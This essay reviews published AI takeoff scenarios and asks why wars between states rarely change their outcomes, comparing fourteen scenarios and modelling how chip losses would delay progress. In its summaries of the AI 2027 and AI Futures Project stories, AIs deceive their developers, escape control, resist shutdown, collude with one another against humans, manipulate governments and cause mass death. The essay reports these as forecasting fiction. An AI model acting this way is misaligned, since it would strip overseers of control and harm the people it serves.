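# Why war and interstate violence are often missing from AI takeoff scenarios

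## What a takeoff scenario is, and how a war could enter one

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who expect a takeoff usually expect AI to speed it up by helping to build better AI systems, which then do AI research faster. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so people who want to prepare for one write scenarios, which are stories, with dates, of how AI might develop. The best known is *AI 2027*, a story about a race between an American and a Chinese AI project, published in 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. Such stories often include spies, stolen software and alarmed presidents, but a war between states seldom changes how they turn out, and readers have begun to ask why.

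### Takeoff, timelines and scenarios

People disagree about how long a takeoff would last and how to measure it. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Takeoff* contrasts a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, with a much faster hard one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two more precise measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses elapsed time, calling a takeoff slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months between an AI that fully automates software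 engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

The length of a takeoff limits how much fighting could happen during it. A takeoff of a few days would be over before a navy could leave port. An 18-month takeoff leaves time for a short war, and one lasting several decades leaves time for more than one war.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the dates depend heavily on which level the forecaster chooses. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some forecasters now expect the decisive steps far sooner. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that 2027 was the year when AI systems would probably become so good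 at research that a company would rather have them alone than the best human researchers without AI.

A probability forecast assigns likelihoods to many possible dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. Eli Lifland gave the same probabilities for June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

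The writer of a scenario picks one path through that spread, not necessarily the middle one, and fills it with events. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by the time AI 2027 came out, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the scenario's contributors. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. A forecaster can give an event a 25 percent chance, but a scenario writer has to include it or leave it out.

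In return, the author gets a chain of causes that readers can argue with and dated claims that they can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had moved at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

Some scenarios are written to recommend or test policies rather than to predict events. The AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the scenario a prescription when it appeared in July. A writer recommending what governments should do has little reason to include a war, so a peaceful recommendation is poor evidence that its author thinks peace is likely. *The future of AI*, by the think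 tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives policy planners five scenarios for testing government policies. CFG considered giving each a probability but decided not to.

### What AI progress runs on

AI progress depends on chips, electricity, researchers, money and algorithms. "Compute" is the field's term for the specialised chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. Gan notes that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company divides its compute between serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer, and a chip in use for one of these is unavailable for the others.

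War can reduce an input, increase it, or divert it to another use. Chips are probably the easiest to lose. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would stop new deliveries, though chips already installed elsewhere would keep working. Electricity is also vulnerable. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagined the United States and China wrecking each other's power grids with electromagnetic pulse weapons, delaying AI in both countries.

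War could increase or reduce funding for AI. A government at war may spend sums that no private investor would risk, while a collapse of trade could cause a slump that frightens investors off. Researchers are the input that a government can most easily redirect, by assigning a company's engineers to break codes or pick targets instead of improving its general models. War affects algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works, through secrecy. An attack can't destroy a method that people already know, but a laboratory that stops publishing keeps its discoveries from everyone who might have built on them, as well as from the enemy.

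The inputs grow at very different rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth at 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 4 percent a year for human researchers. A war that halted compute growth would therefore slow the trend far more than one that halted workforce growth.

How much more depends on how compute turns into progress. Gan writes the relation for a single company as

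dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. K is the company's compute, x is the share of that compute used to build stronger models, and φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed, and assumes that compute doubles every six months.

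This model does not include war, but it can be used to estimate how a war would affect a takeoff. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, during which compute keeps growing. If a war stopped that growth on the first day and changed nothing else, the starting compute would take just under 32 months to deliver the same research effort. If the war also destroyed half of the company's compute that day, the takeoff would last about 45 months. Gan's numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurement, so neither figure is a forecast. Still, they suggest that losing chips could delay a takeoff by a year or two without ending it.

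How much a chip blockade would slow a takeoff depends mainly on whether research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats better algorithms as the result of both, and examines how easily one can substitute for the other. If substitution is easy, a company with thousands of automated researchers could use their labour to make up for the chips it lost. Otherwise, those researchers would be held up waiting for experiments to finish.

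Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* is closer to the first view. It argues that about half of AI's gains since 2020 came from better algorithms, so tenfold faster progress on algorithms would make AI as a whole improve five times as fast, even with a fixed stock of chips. That reasoning applies to a war that starts after AI has taken over the research, but much less to one that starts earlier, while people still do most of it.

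### What counts as violence between states

Armed conflict is the use of military force by one state against another, from a single missile strike to a world war. In a blockade, a navy or air force stops ships and aircraft from reaching a territory. A blockade may kill nobody, but it works only because of the threat of force, unlike an export ban, in which a government forbids its own companies to sell. Sabotage is covert damage to a rival's project through cyberattacks, insiders or physical means such as arson.

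Espionage alone does not belong on this list because it damages nothing. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the owner with a working model and the same chips and staff. The theft may speed up the thief's own AI development, and it may start a dispute. A hacker who uses the same access to corrupt the model commits sabotage.

Counting the theft of model weights as violence would also be impractical, because theft is so common in these scenarios that few would then be free of violence, leaving little absence to explain. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, begins after China has stolen the leading American model. An AI turning on humanity does not count as interstate violence either, since no state attacks another.

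### Four roles for violence

An imagined blockade of an island whose factories make AI chips can illustrate the difference between absent and threatened violence. In many scenarios, nothing like a blockade happens or is even mentioned, so violence is absent. In a scenario where violence is threatened, a general briefs the president on a blockade and warships leave port, but the rival backs down and all cargo still arrives.

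Violence can also be a consequence of AI. The 2024 Strange Cities essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that such wars are a real danger because automated research would speed up military technology, and new weapons could undo the conditions that now keep the peace. For example, a nuclear power could lose its ability to strike back after a first attack. In a scenario of this kind, the island's blockade is an effect of AI.

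The blockade is a driver only if it changes how AI develops. It could cut off the supply of chips and leave data centers half empty, so that a system is finished two years late, is finished first in another country, or belongs to an army instead of a company. A simple test is to remove the event from the scenario. If AI still arrives on the same date, under the same control and with the same result, the event was not a driver.

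A war that AI causes is a driver as well as a consequence if it goes on to change AI's course. A threat of attack can also change AI's course, if a government slows its programme out of fear. That possibility is important, but only violence that actually takes place counts as a driver here.

### War over AI and war from outside causes

Some wars would start because of AI, for instance if one state attacked another to stop it from gaining a lead the attacker could never close. Others would start over territory, independence, oil or a leader's place in history, but would still affect AI. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasters who consider a conflict over Taiwan for assuming that it would be largely about AI. It argues that China might well act for much older reasons, before leaders on either side take advanced AI seriously.

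The risk of a war over AI grows as AI improves, whatever the year, while the risk of a war from causes unrelated to AI accumulates over time. If a war of the second kind has a 3 percent chance of starting in any given year, it has a 3 percent chance of coming before an AI that is one year away and about a 26 percent chance of coming before one that is ten years away.

When the post was written, some prominent forecasters had moved their dates into the 2030s, and its author conceded that anyone confident of a takeoff before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Lifland and colleagues have since returned to 2027, which weakens the argument for readers who trust their forecast but not for those with longer timelines.

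The targets may also differ. States fighting over AI have a strong reason to attack data centers and fabs, the factories that make chips. In a war about something else, those buildings might survive because nobody considered them worth attacking. But a war that began over something else can become a war over AI. The Taiwan post describes leaders who grasp the importance of AI halfway through such a war. AI would then become a matter of national security, with secret projects, attacks on fabs and data centers, and little room for safety research.

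### Is war really missing?

Early evidence on whether these scenarios overlook war is mixed. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another long period of slow AI progress: a technical plateau, compute shortages, tight credit, public backlash and regulation. They don't list war, although it could cause a compute shortage. Elsewhere, however, they cite a crisis over Taiwan as the sort of event that deserves full planning even if it seems unlikely. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it is unclear whether a war would count as one.

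Some scenarios do include war. In "Hot War", one of CFG's endings, an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute. The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, and reports that cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

Omissions are not always errors. Even the Taiwan post says a forecast can reasonably ignore outside shocks, as long as the forecaster tells readers and estimates the chance of such a shock when it is significant. The questions are therefore whether war is really missing from takeoff scenarios and, if it is, whether that is a mistake.

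## What the published scenarios say about war, sabotage and blockade

Of fourteen takeoff scenarios published in 2025 and 2026, five include violence that changes the course of AI, and four of those five include fighting. It is therefore wrong to say that takeoff scenarios in general leave out war, but they almost never include wars that start for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Fourteen scenarios compared

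The fourteen come from seven works. AI 2027 and AI 2040 supply one each. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post from April 2025, keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but adds a war over Taiwan. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another forum post, is a personal "mainline" forecast that a writer named Romeo wrote over three Sundays. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes AI 2027 so that three American companies compete closely instead of one leading easily, and a dangerous AI fights back when people try to shut it down.

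CFG contributes five scenarios with two endings each. Four more come from *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report on a March 2025 workshop. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Canadian government, and about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry took part. The table omits a fifth scenario discussed there, "AI Stall", because it assumes that AI barely improves after 2026, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota call highly unrealistic.

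In the table, a "what-if" explores an assumption that its author does not necessarily think likely, and a "policy test" gives officials a possible future to plan for. The role listed is the strongest that violence plays in any of a scenario's endings. "Threatened" includes scenarios that describe war as a danger but in which it does not happen. A dash means that no actual or threatened violence affects AI in the story.

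| Scenario | Year | Type | Sabotage | Blockade | Armed conflict | Role of violence | Effect on AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2025 | Prediction | Cyberattacks, little damage | Considered | – | Threatened | – |
| AI 2040 | 2026 | Recommendation | – | – | – | Threatened | Governments slow AI without a war |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | 2025 | What-if | – | – | China invades Taiwan in 2026 | Driver | Compute hits a limit for about five years |
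| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | 2025 | Prediction | By both sides, for about a year | Taiwan, 2034 | Drone and robot war, in one of two branches | Driver | Both sides slow down; US receives 40% fewer new AI chips |
| AI Futures Project: competing superhuman AIs | 2026 | What-if | Cyberattacks, temporary damage | – | Iran strikes a data center in 2027; US retaliates | Driver | Treaty shuts down about 90% of AI compute for months |
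| CFG: Plateau | 2025 | Policy test | – | – | – | Absent | – |
| CFG: Big AI | 2025 | Policy test | – | – | – | Absent | – |
| CFG: Diplomacy | 2025 | Policy test | – | – | Officials consider a Taiwan conflict | Threatened | – |
| CFG: Arms race | 2025 | Policy test | US cyberattack on China's main AI site | Taiwan, in one ending | Invasion of Taiwan, in the other ending | Driver | China loses a month; then compute grows more slowly, or military AI pauses |
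| CFG: Take-off | 2025 | Policy test | – | – | – | Absent | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Precarious Precipice | 2026 | Policy test | A risk | – | A risk | Threatened | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Hypercompetition | 2026 | Policy test | A risk | – | A risk | Threatened | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Hyperpower | 2026 | Policy test | The leader undermines its rivals | – | – | Driver | Rivals never catch up |
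| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Rogue ASI | 2026 | Policy test | – | – | – | Absent | – |

Violence between states drives events in five scenarios, is only threatened in another five, and is absent from four. Whenever states seriously damage each other in these scenarios, the violence changes AI's development rather than only resulting from it.

"Hyperpower" is the most doubtful of the five drivers. In this scenario, one company or government reaches superintelligence first and uses it to undermine everyone else's progress. It meets the test because a rival might catch up without the sabotage. But the sabotage is described in only one sentence, and if a company carried it out, it would not be violence between states. A stricter count would exclude "Hyperpower" and leave four drivers.

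The result also depends on whether one counts scenarios or works. Fighting breaks out in four of the fourteen scenarios but in four of the seven works, so a reader is more likely to find a war in a whole work than in a single storyline. Among CFG's ten endings, one has an invasion and another has a blockade.

The fourteen scenarios in the table are not a random sample. The "Optimistic" timeline and the 2032 story are included partly because they contain a war, which raises the share of violent scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list seven scenario studies by other writers, but only two, AI 2027 and CFG's, are in the table. Older works are missing too, including Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024).

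The writers also didn't work independently of one another. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, commented publicly on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, and advised CFG on its scenario. CFG also thanks Lifland, Cass-Beggs and da Mota for their help. Counting more scenarios by these writers won't reveal any blind spot they share.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* presents eight more scenarios, three of which are described by Geopolitic.ro (2025). "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s" are about which countries gain power from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI because of a large AI malfunction.

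### A war that destroys the chip supply

The "Optimistic" timeline gives war the largest effect on AI of any scenario in the table. A trade war causes a depression and cuts the United States off from most Taiwanese chips. China then invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had always planned, because it is short of computing power. The United States does not intervene. Engineers at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their plant so that China can't have it. The United States and China start building replacements, but these will take more than four years, and until then nobody can add much computing power. By the end of 2027, AI progress is very slow.

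The slowdown depends on a technical guess as well as on the invasion. By early 2027 China's leading AI company has a model somewhat better at research than its best human researcher, and it can run thousands of copies. The company expected the copies to work like thousands of extra staff, which might have made up for the missing chips. But the copies think too much alike. Researchers compare them to about ten extremely fast colleagues, and research speeds up only threefold. If the copies had produced more varied ideas, the company might have kept improving its algorithms, which still had room to become about a hundred times more efficient.

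The US president also limits the share of chips that the leading American company may use for itself, and for a time this limit holds back American AI more than the chip shortage does. Without the invasion, the story would still be very different, since TSMC would survive and both countries could eventually buy or seize more chips. But the depression and the trade war had already slowed the growth of compute before the invasion.

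The author did not consider this the most likely future. The post is a "proof-of-concept counter" to people who thought AI 2027's outcome was inevitable, and the word "optimistic" is partly a joke.

The main criticism is that the story stops too soon. The AI 2027 team had invited people to write alternatives, and a reply on the team's behalf called this one the best so far but said it did not meet the team's standard. According to the reply, a chip shortage could explain why AGI does not arrive in 2027, but the story leaves open what happens in 2028 and 2029. The objection is fair, because the story ends with new factories under construction and research continuing, without showing how long the delay lasts.

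Another commenter thought the delay could make things worse. With TSMC gone, the United States and China might both reach powerful but unreliable AI by 2030, and neither would have enough of a lead to stop and fix it. The author hoped the shortage would instead give the two governments time to agree on limits to new chip factories. The last chapter leaves both possibilities open.

### The blockade of 2034

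*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the 2032 story, in which China waits until 2034 to blockade Taiwan and does so only in response to American cyberattacks. The story splits into branches in January 2033, when AI takes over all the coding at the leading companies. In one branch, a new kind of algorithm produces superintelligence within months. The United States is ahead, China can't copy the work quickly enough, and no war occurs.

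In the other branch, AI has to learn from its use in ordinary workplaces, which takes much longer. China has more robots and can build chip factories faster. By early 2034 it can make a chip for $500 that costs $1,000 to make in the West and sells to American companies for $2,500. China takes the lead, and late that year the American government, fearing defeat, steps up its cyberattacks on Chinese AI companies and worries less about detection. China discovers the attacks, blockades Taiwan, and strikes back through spies inside the American AI industry.

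The blockade cuts the flow of new AI chips to American companies by 40 percent, even though much chip production has moved to the United States by then. The sabotage grows into a war fought with drones and robots, which China wins because it can manufacture more drones, robots and chips.

The story's dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Romeo puts the normal gap in this branch between automated coding and superintelligence at about 18 months. China doesn't get a superhuman AI researcher until April 2035, about 27 months after coding was automated. Sabotage slows both sides, so it may account for part of the extra nine months, but Romeo doesn't say how much. The story was written in three days, so its dates may not be that exact.

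The two branches are useful to compare because they share an author and a history up to 2033. War appears only in the branch where takeoff is slow. China has a motive to interfere in the fast branch too, since it is losing, and it considers stealing the leading American model. But it has no quick way to do it, and the race ends within months. Romeo called the whole story a very central picture of how the future might go, so at least one forecaster included a war in a personal view of what was likely.

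### Two endings to an arms race

CFG's "Arms race" has the most detailed account of sabotage. The United States and China each run a secret state AI project, and China has already stolen several American models. In February 2028 an American cyberattack disables much of the power supply at China's main AI site, which delays the Chinese project by a month. China attacks the power grids near American data centers in return, but gas generators keep most of the machines running. In July China proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to its actions around Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot check whether China would comply.

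A month later, in the ending called "Hot War", Chinese troops land in Taiwan. The island's leading chip factories explode, and drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. When China starts losing, its president orders strikes on several American data centers to interrupt the AI services that American forces are using in battle. The data centers are therefore targeted for their military use, regardless of any research done there. The United States hits Chinese data centers and warns that it will treat another such strike like the start of a nuclear war. The story ends there, so readers don't learn what state AI is in.

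In the other ending, "Multipolar World", China surrounds Taiwan with ships instead. The United States gives the ships 72 hours to leave, and China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the secret American AI projects stop. Both sides back down. The United States pauses some of its military AI programs on condition that China does the same, and inspectors from other countries move into major data centers and chip factories. Later, governments restrict commercial AI as well, because nobody can reliably tell ordinary use of a model from secret training.

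The blockade has a clearer effect on AI than the invasion in the other ending. It leads to controls that last for more than a year, without destroying anything. The invasion destroys factories and data centers, but the story ends before showing the effects of the shortage. The controls are due in large part to the nuclear threat, however, and a blockade without one might have achieved far less.

### A drone strike and a treaty

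In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, an AI tries to start a war. Agent-4, a powerful American system with goals of its own, escapes from its developer and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept. Together with a Chinese AI, it spreads hostility to the United States, gains control of weapons, and helps terrorist groups make viruses. The two AIs estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on getting people to fight each other.

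In one published scenario, Iranian drones hit a large data center in the United Arab Emirates on December 4, 2027. The data center belongs to the leading American AI company, and Iran calls the attack self-defence against runaway American AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure, then stops on the advice of its own AI. After failing to bring about a larger war, the AIs negotiate with one another and help arrange a treaty.

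From January 2028 the treaty shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. Most of it comes back over the following year, with new chips that can run only the AI that enforces the agreement. At the end of the year, a speed limit replaces a ban on AI research.

The strike barely counts as a driver, because it damages one data center while the treaty shuts down hundreds. Without it, the nuclear warnings and the viruses would still have given the United States reasons to negotiate. Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he had seen similar turns in tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that "perhaps there really would have been WW3".

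### War as a danger that never arrives

Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to the pattern that critics complain about. They built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five rates), whether people can control it (two levels), and how many developers are at the front (three options). From the 30 possible combinations, they chose those that seemed most useful for security policy. They listed "global conflict" separately from these uncertainties, among other influences that they mostly did not build into the scenarios.

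The published scenarios do include the risk that AI could cause a war. In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments control superintelligence at the same time, and the risk of a catastrophic war is much higher. No war starts, partly because the scenario depends on there having been no successful first strike. Several superintelligences coexist only because no developer felt sure enough of its lead, or safe enough from retaliation, to destroy its competitors in advance. A successful attack would have led to "Hyperpower", in which there is a single winner.

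The effect of war on AI gets far less attention than the effect of AI on war. The report mentions that a cyber disaster or another catastrophe on a global scale could stall AI progress, but in its own scenario of a stall, the cause is unspecified research obstacles. Conflict is more prominent in its policy advice, which says governments should consider rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", an idea it connects with the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

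Security specialists give attacks more attention. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers on the contest between the United States and China. Karl Mueller's paper is entirely about preventing attacks on AGI projects. Miles Brundage warns that a government might strike first if it believed that a rival was about to make the government's own nuclear weapons useless. Because these papers analyse risks rather than tell stories, they can leave open whether an attack happens and how it affects AI.

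Exercises can let the players decide how to respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which participants respond to a sudden crisis for American security or the economy. The writer of a single storyline has to choose the response as well as the crisis.

### Wars that start for other reasons

In all four scenarios with fighting, the war is at least partly connected to AI. Iran attacks to slow American AI. The drone war in the 2032 story grows out of sabotage against AI companies. The two invasions of Taiwan are only partly caused by AI. In the "Optimistic" timeline, AI brings forward a war that China had planned anyway. In CFG's "Arms race", American intelligence finds signs of an invasion planned for 2029, and the contest over AI helps trigger it in 2028. Neither story shows what would happen if the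 invasion had nothing to do with AI.

Other conflicts play little part in the scenarios. Russia gains ground in Ukraine during CFG's "Arms race", with no visible effect on AI. In one sentence of CFG's "Diplomacy", a crisis in the Middle East helps explain why neither Washington nor Beijing organises an efficient military AI programme. This is the only case in the fourteen scenarios where a conflict that AI did not cause has any influence on AI.

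People who write about Taiwan do describe such a conflict. *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025) begins in April 2028, when China blockades the island to gain control of it. The Chinese navy threatens to seize or sink any ship that leaves without a Chinese inspection. Aircraft must land on the mainland before flying on, and China threatens to bomb the runways of airports that let them evade the rule. At first, China only carries out inspections. A blockade of that kind might delay chip deliveries without stopping them, a possibility that none of the fourteen AI scenarios explores.

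So wars with causes other than AI are often missing from the scenarios, and this is probably truer of numerical forecasts than of stories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are meant to include every relevant influence, did not mention the possibility of a conflict.

The fighting in these scenarios also never makes AI as a whole advance faster. It either slows AI or helps one country at another's expense. The "Optimistic" timeline comes nearest to an exception. After the invasion, China pools its resources in an all-out effort to overtake the United States, and both governments rush to build the world's largest chip factory. Even then, the first new chips arrive only after more than four years of construction.

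## AI 2027 and AI 2040: threats of force without a war

The United States and China don't fight a war in either ending of AI 2027, although the story contains most of the conditions for one. Chinese spies steal an American model, American hackers attack a Chinese data center, both countries move forces around Taiwan, and the Pentagon plans missile strikes. AI 2040, the same team's recommendation to governments, avoids a war by design.

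*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that may be plotting against it, and in the "slowdown" ending it goes back to a safer one. The team wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation, and then added the slowdown ending as a more hopeful one. They aimed for accuracy and had about 25 tabletop exercises to draw on, so the lack of a war at least partly reflects their judgement about what is likely.

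### A stolen model and a failed cyberattack

In AI 2027, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and is six months behind OpenBrain. Its leader starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Communist Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips. China does neither, and its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's best model instead. Theft is a reasonable choice because DeepCent is short of good algorithms as well as chips, and a blockade would not supply the algorithms.

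In February 2027, the spies copy a model called Agent-2 from about 25 servers in under two hours, with an insider's help. Agent-2 can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, so stealing it gives DeepCent a real boost. This nonviolent theft affects the pace of AI more than any other hostile act before the story splits.

In *AI 2027*, the US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they "fail to do serious, immediate damage". By then, 40 percent of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, and a month later the scenario turns to new algorithms.

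The plot of AI 2027 would be almost the same without the cyberattacks and military movements. Their main effect is tighter security on both sides. Some Chinese data centers with weak security stay out of the national project for fear of American hackers. In the United States, new security rules push out some foreign staff and people worried about AI safety. Losing them does little harm to OpenBrain, since AI already writes its code.

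Other conflicts affect the story even less. In February 2027, AI rises to second place on the American government's list of priorities, behind the crisis of the moment. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this might be an arms buildup around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home. They don't choose one, because nothing later in the story depends on it. But a buildup around Taiwan would almost certainly affect a company that gets most of its chips from there.

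### Attack plans that nobody uses

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments understand by August 2027 that AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers, as a last resort if the American lead is threatened. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Doves would rather try another theft, perhaps by breaking into a data center. Neither government attacks, and the plans don't affect the pace of AI progress.

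In AI 2027, China falls further behind even as the gap in months shrinks. In 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms about 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals about nine months of ordinary research. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's research has gone from 10 times normal speed in June to 25 times, so those two months equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. Chinese leaders therefore have much more to fear than they had a year earlier, and the rest of the plot depends on their restraint.

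AI 2027 also depends on American restraint to avoid war. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it. Those who want to continue argue that stopping would give DeepCent the lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Sabotage would probably require kinetic strikes, and both options "seem extreme and unlikely".

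If the United States could safely destroy Tianwan, OpenBrain would have time to deal with Agent-4 without losing its lead. The assumption that force is not a realistic option therefore helps keep AI development fast. That assumption is easy to defend, since an attack would hit a nuclear-armed country at the site of the world's largest nuclear power plant, but AI 2027 does not make this argument.

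### The race ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader understands that the United States could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI may be escaping human control. He offers large concessions in return for a pause. The US president refuses because the United States is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December.

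China's inaction in those weeks is the weakest part of this ending. Its leader has a strong motive to act, the Americans have refused his best offer, and some of his advisers already want to move against Taiwan. Yet the ending never shows him considering force and rejecting it.

AI 2027 does not explain why China doesn't attack, so readers have to infer the reasons from details that appear elsewhere for other purposes. China lost its last spy inside OpenBrain in August, so its leaders may not know how little time they have. An invasion takes longer to prepare than the few weeks left. OpenBrain's computers are also spread over campuses across the United States, which makes them harder to destroy than a single site. Any of these reasons might be enough to explain why China holds back.

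AI 2027 explains the peace better from 2028 onwards, because AI systems are advising both governments. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Each country sets up special zones for factories, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. Fear of war therefore gives the AIs far more physical power, though it can no longer speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

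The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. In 2029 they arrange a treaty that replaces both with a joint successor, because they "didn't want to have to fight each other". The successor kills almost everyone the following year. The AIs' shared interest is a clear reason for peace in 2029, but it can't explain why China's human leaders held back in November 2027.

### The slowdown ending

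Here the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The president closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. The delay lets DeepCent catch up by December, but China fears that the Americans' larger supply of chips will decide the race.

The story comes closest to war when China, which wants both countries to slow AI development, considers attacking if the United States refuses. China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI, merging the two projects, or creating an international regulator. The governments do nothing because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technical methods for detecting cheating.

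Those are good reasons for the lack of a treaty, but they don't explain why China doesn't go to war. China was considering war in case it could not get an agreement. Once the talks have failed, a reader would expect it either to attack or to decide that war would do too much harm, but it does neither.

American sabotage is much more effective in this ending. By February 2028, hundreds of thousands of AI agents are working on ways to disrupt Tianwan, and they slow China's progress by 40 percent, so three months of work at DeepCent takes five. The attacks meet the test for a driver, since without them China would be closer to the lead or ahead. That raises the number of scenarios in which violence is a driver from five of the fourteen to six, although AI 2027 still contains no fighting. The hackers' success, after four more months of AI progress, also undercuts the argument from October that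 serious sabotage would probably need kinetic strikes.

That same month, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for the president. He can hold back and let China get ahead, race until America can defeat China, or make a deal. Safer-3 warns that China might respond to racing with war, possibly nuclear war, and China is already making vague threats. The president races anyway. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

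He turns out to be right, but the story doesn't explain why. American superintelligence arrives in April, and in July China's AI secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The resulting treaty ends the danger of war. By June Chinese leaders trust their AI, which may explain why they stay calm in the last weeks before the deal, but not why they stay calm through the winter and spring.

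The team's lessons from the scenario include that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, and that a losing country may prefer war to surrender. Yet both endings contain a deal. Two endings can't cover every possibility, but a third, in which China fought, would have tested the team's claim.

### Why a losing state might strike

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, explains the danger more directly on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons as a source of decisive advantage. Whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it immediately, perhaps to change a rival's government without bloodshed, and a country that expects to come second has just as strong an incentive to prevent that. If America were three months ahead, China might have to choose between giving up and doing "something dramatic", such as striking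 American data centers. In the best case, the same pressure would lead to a deal, but he leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

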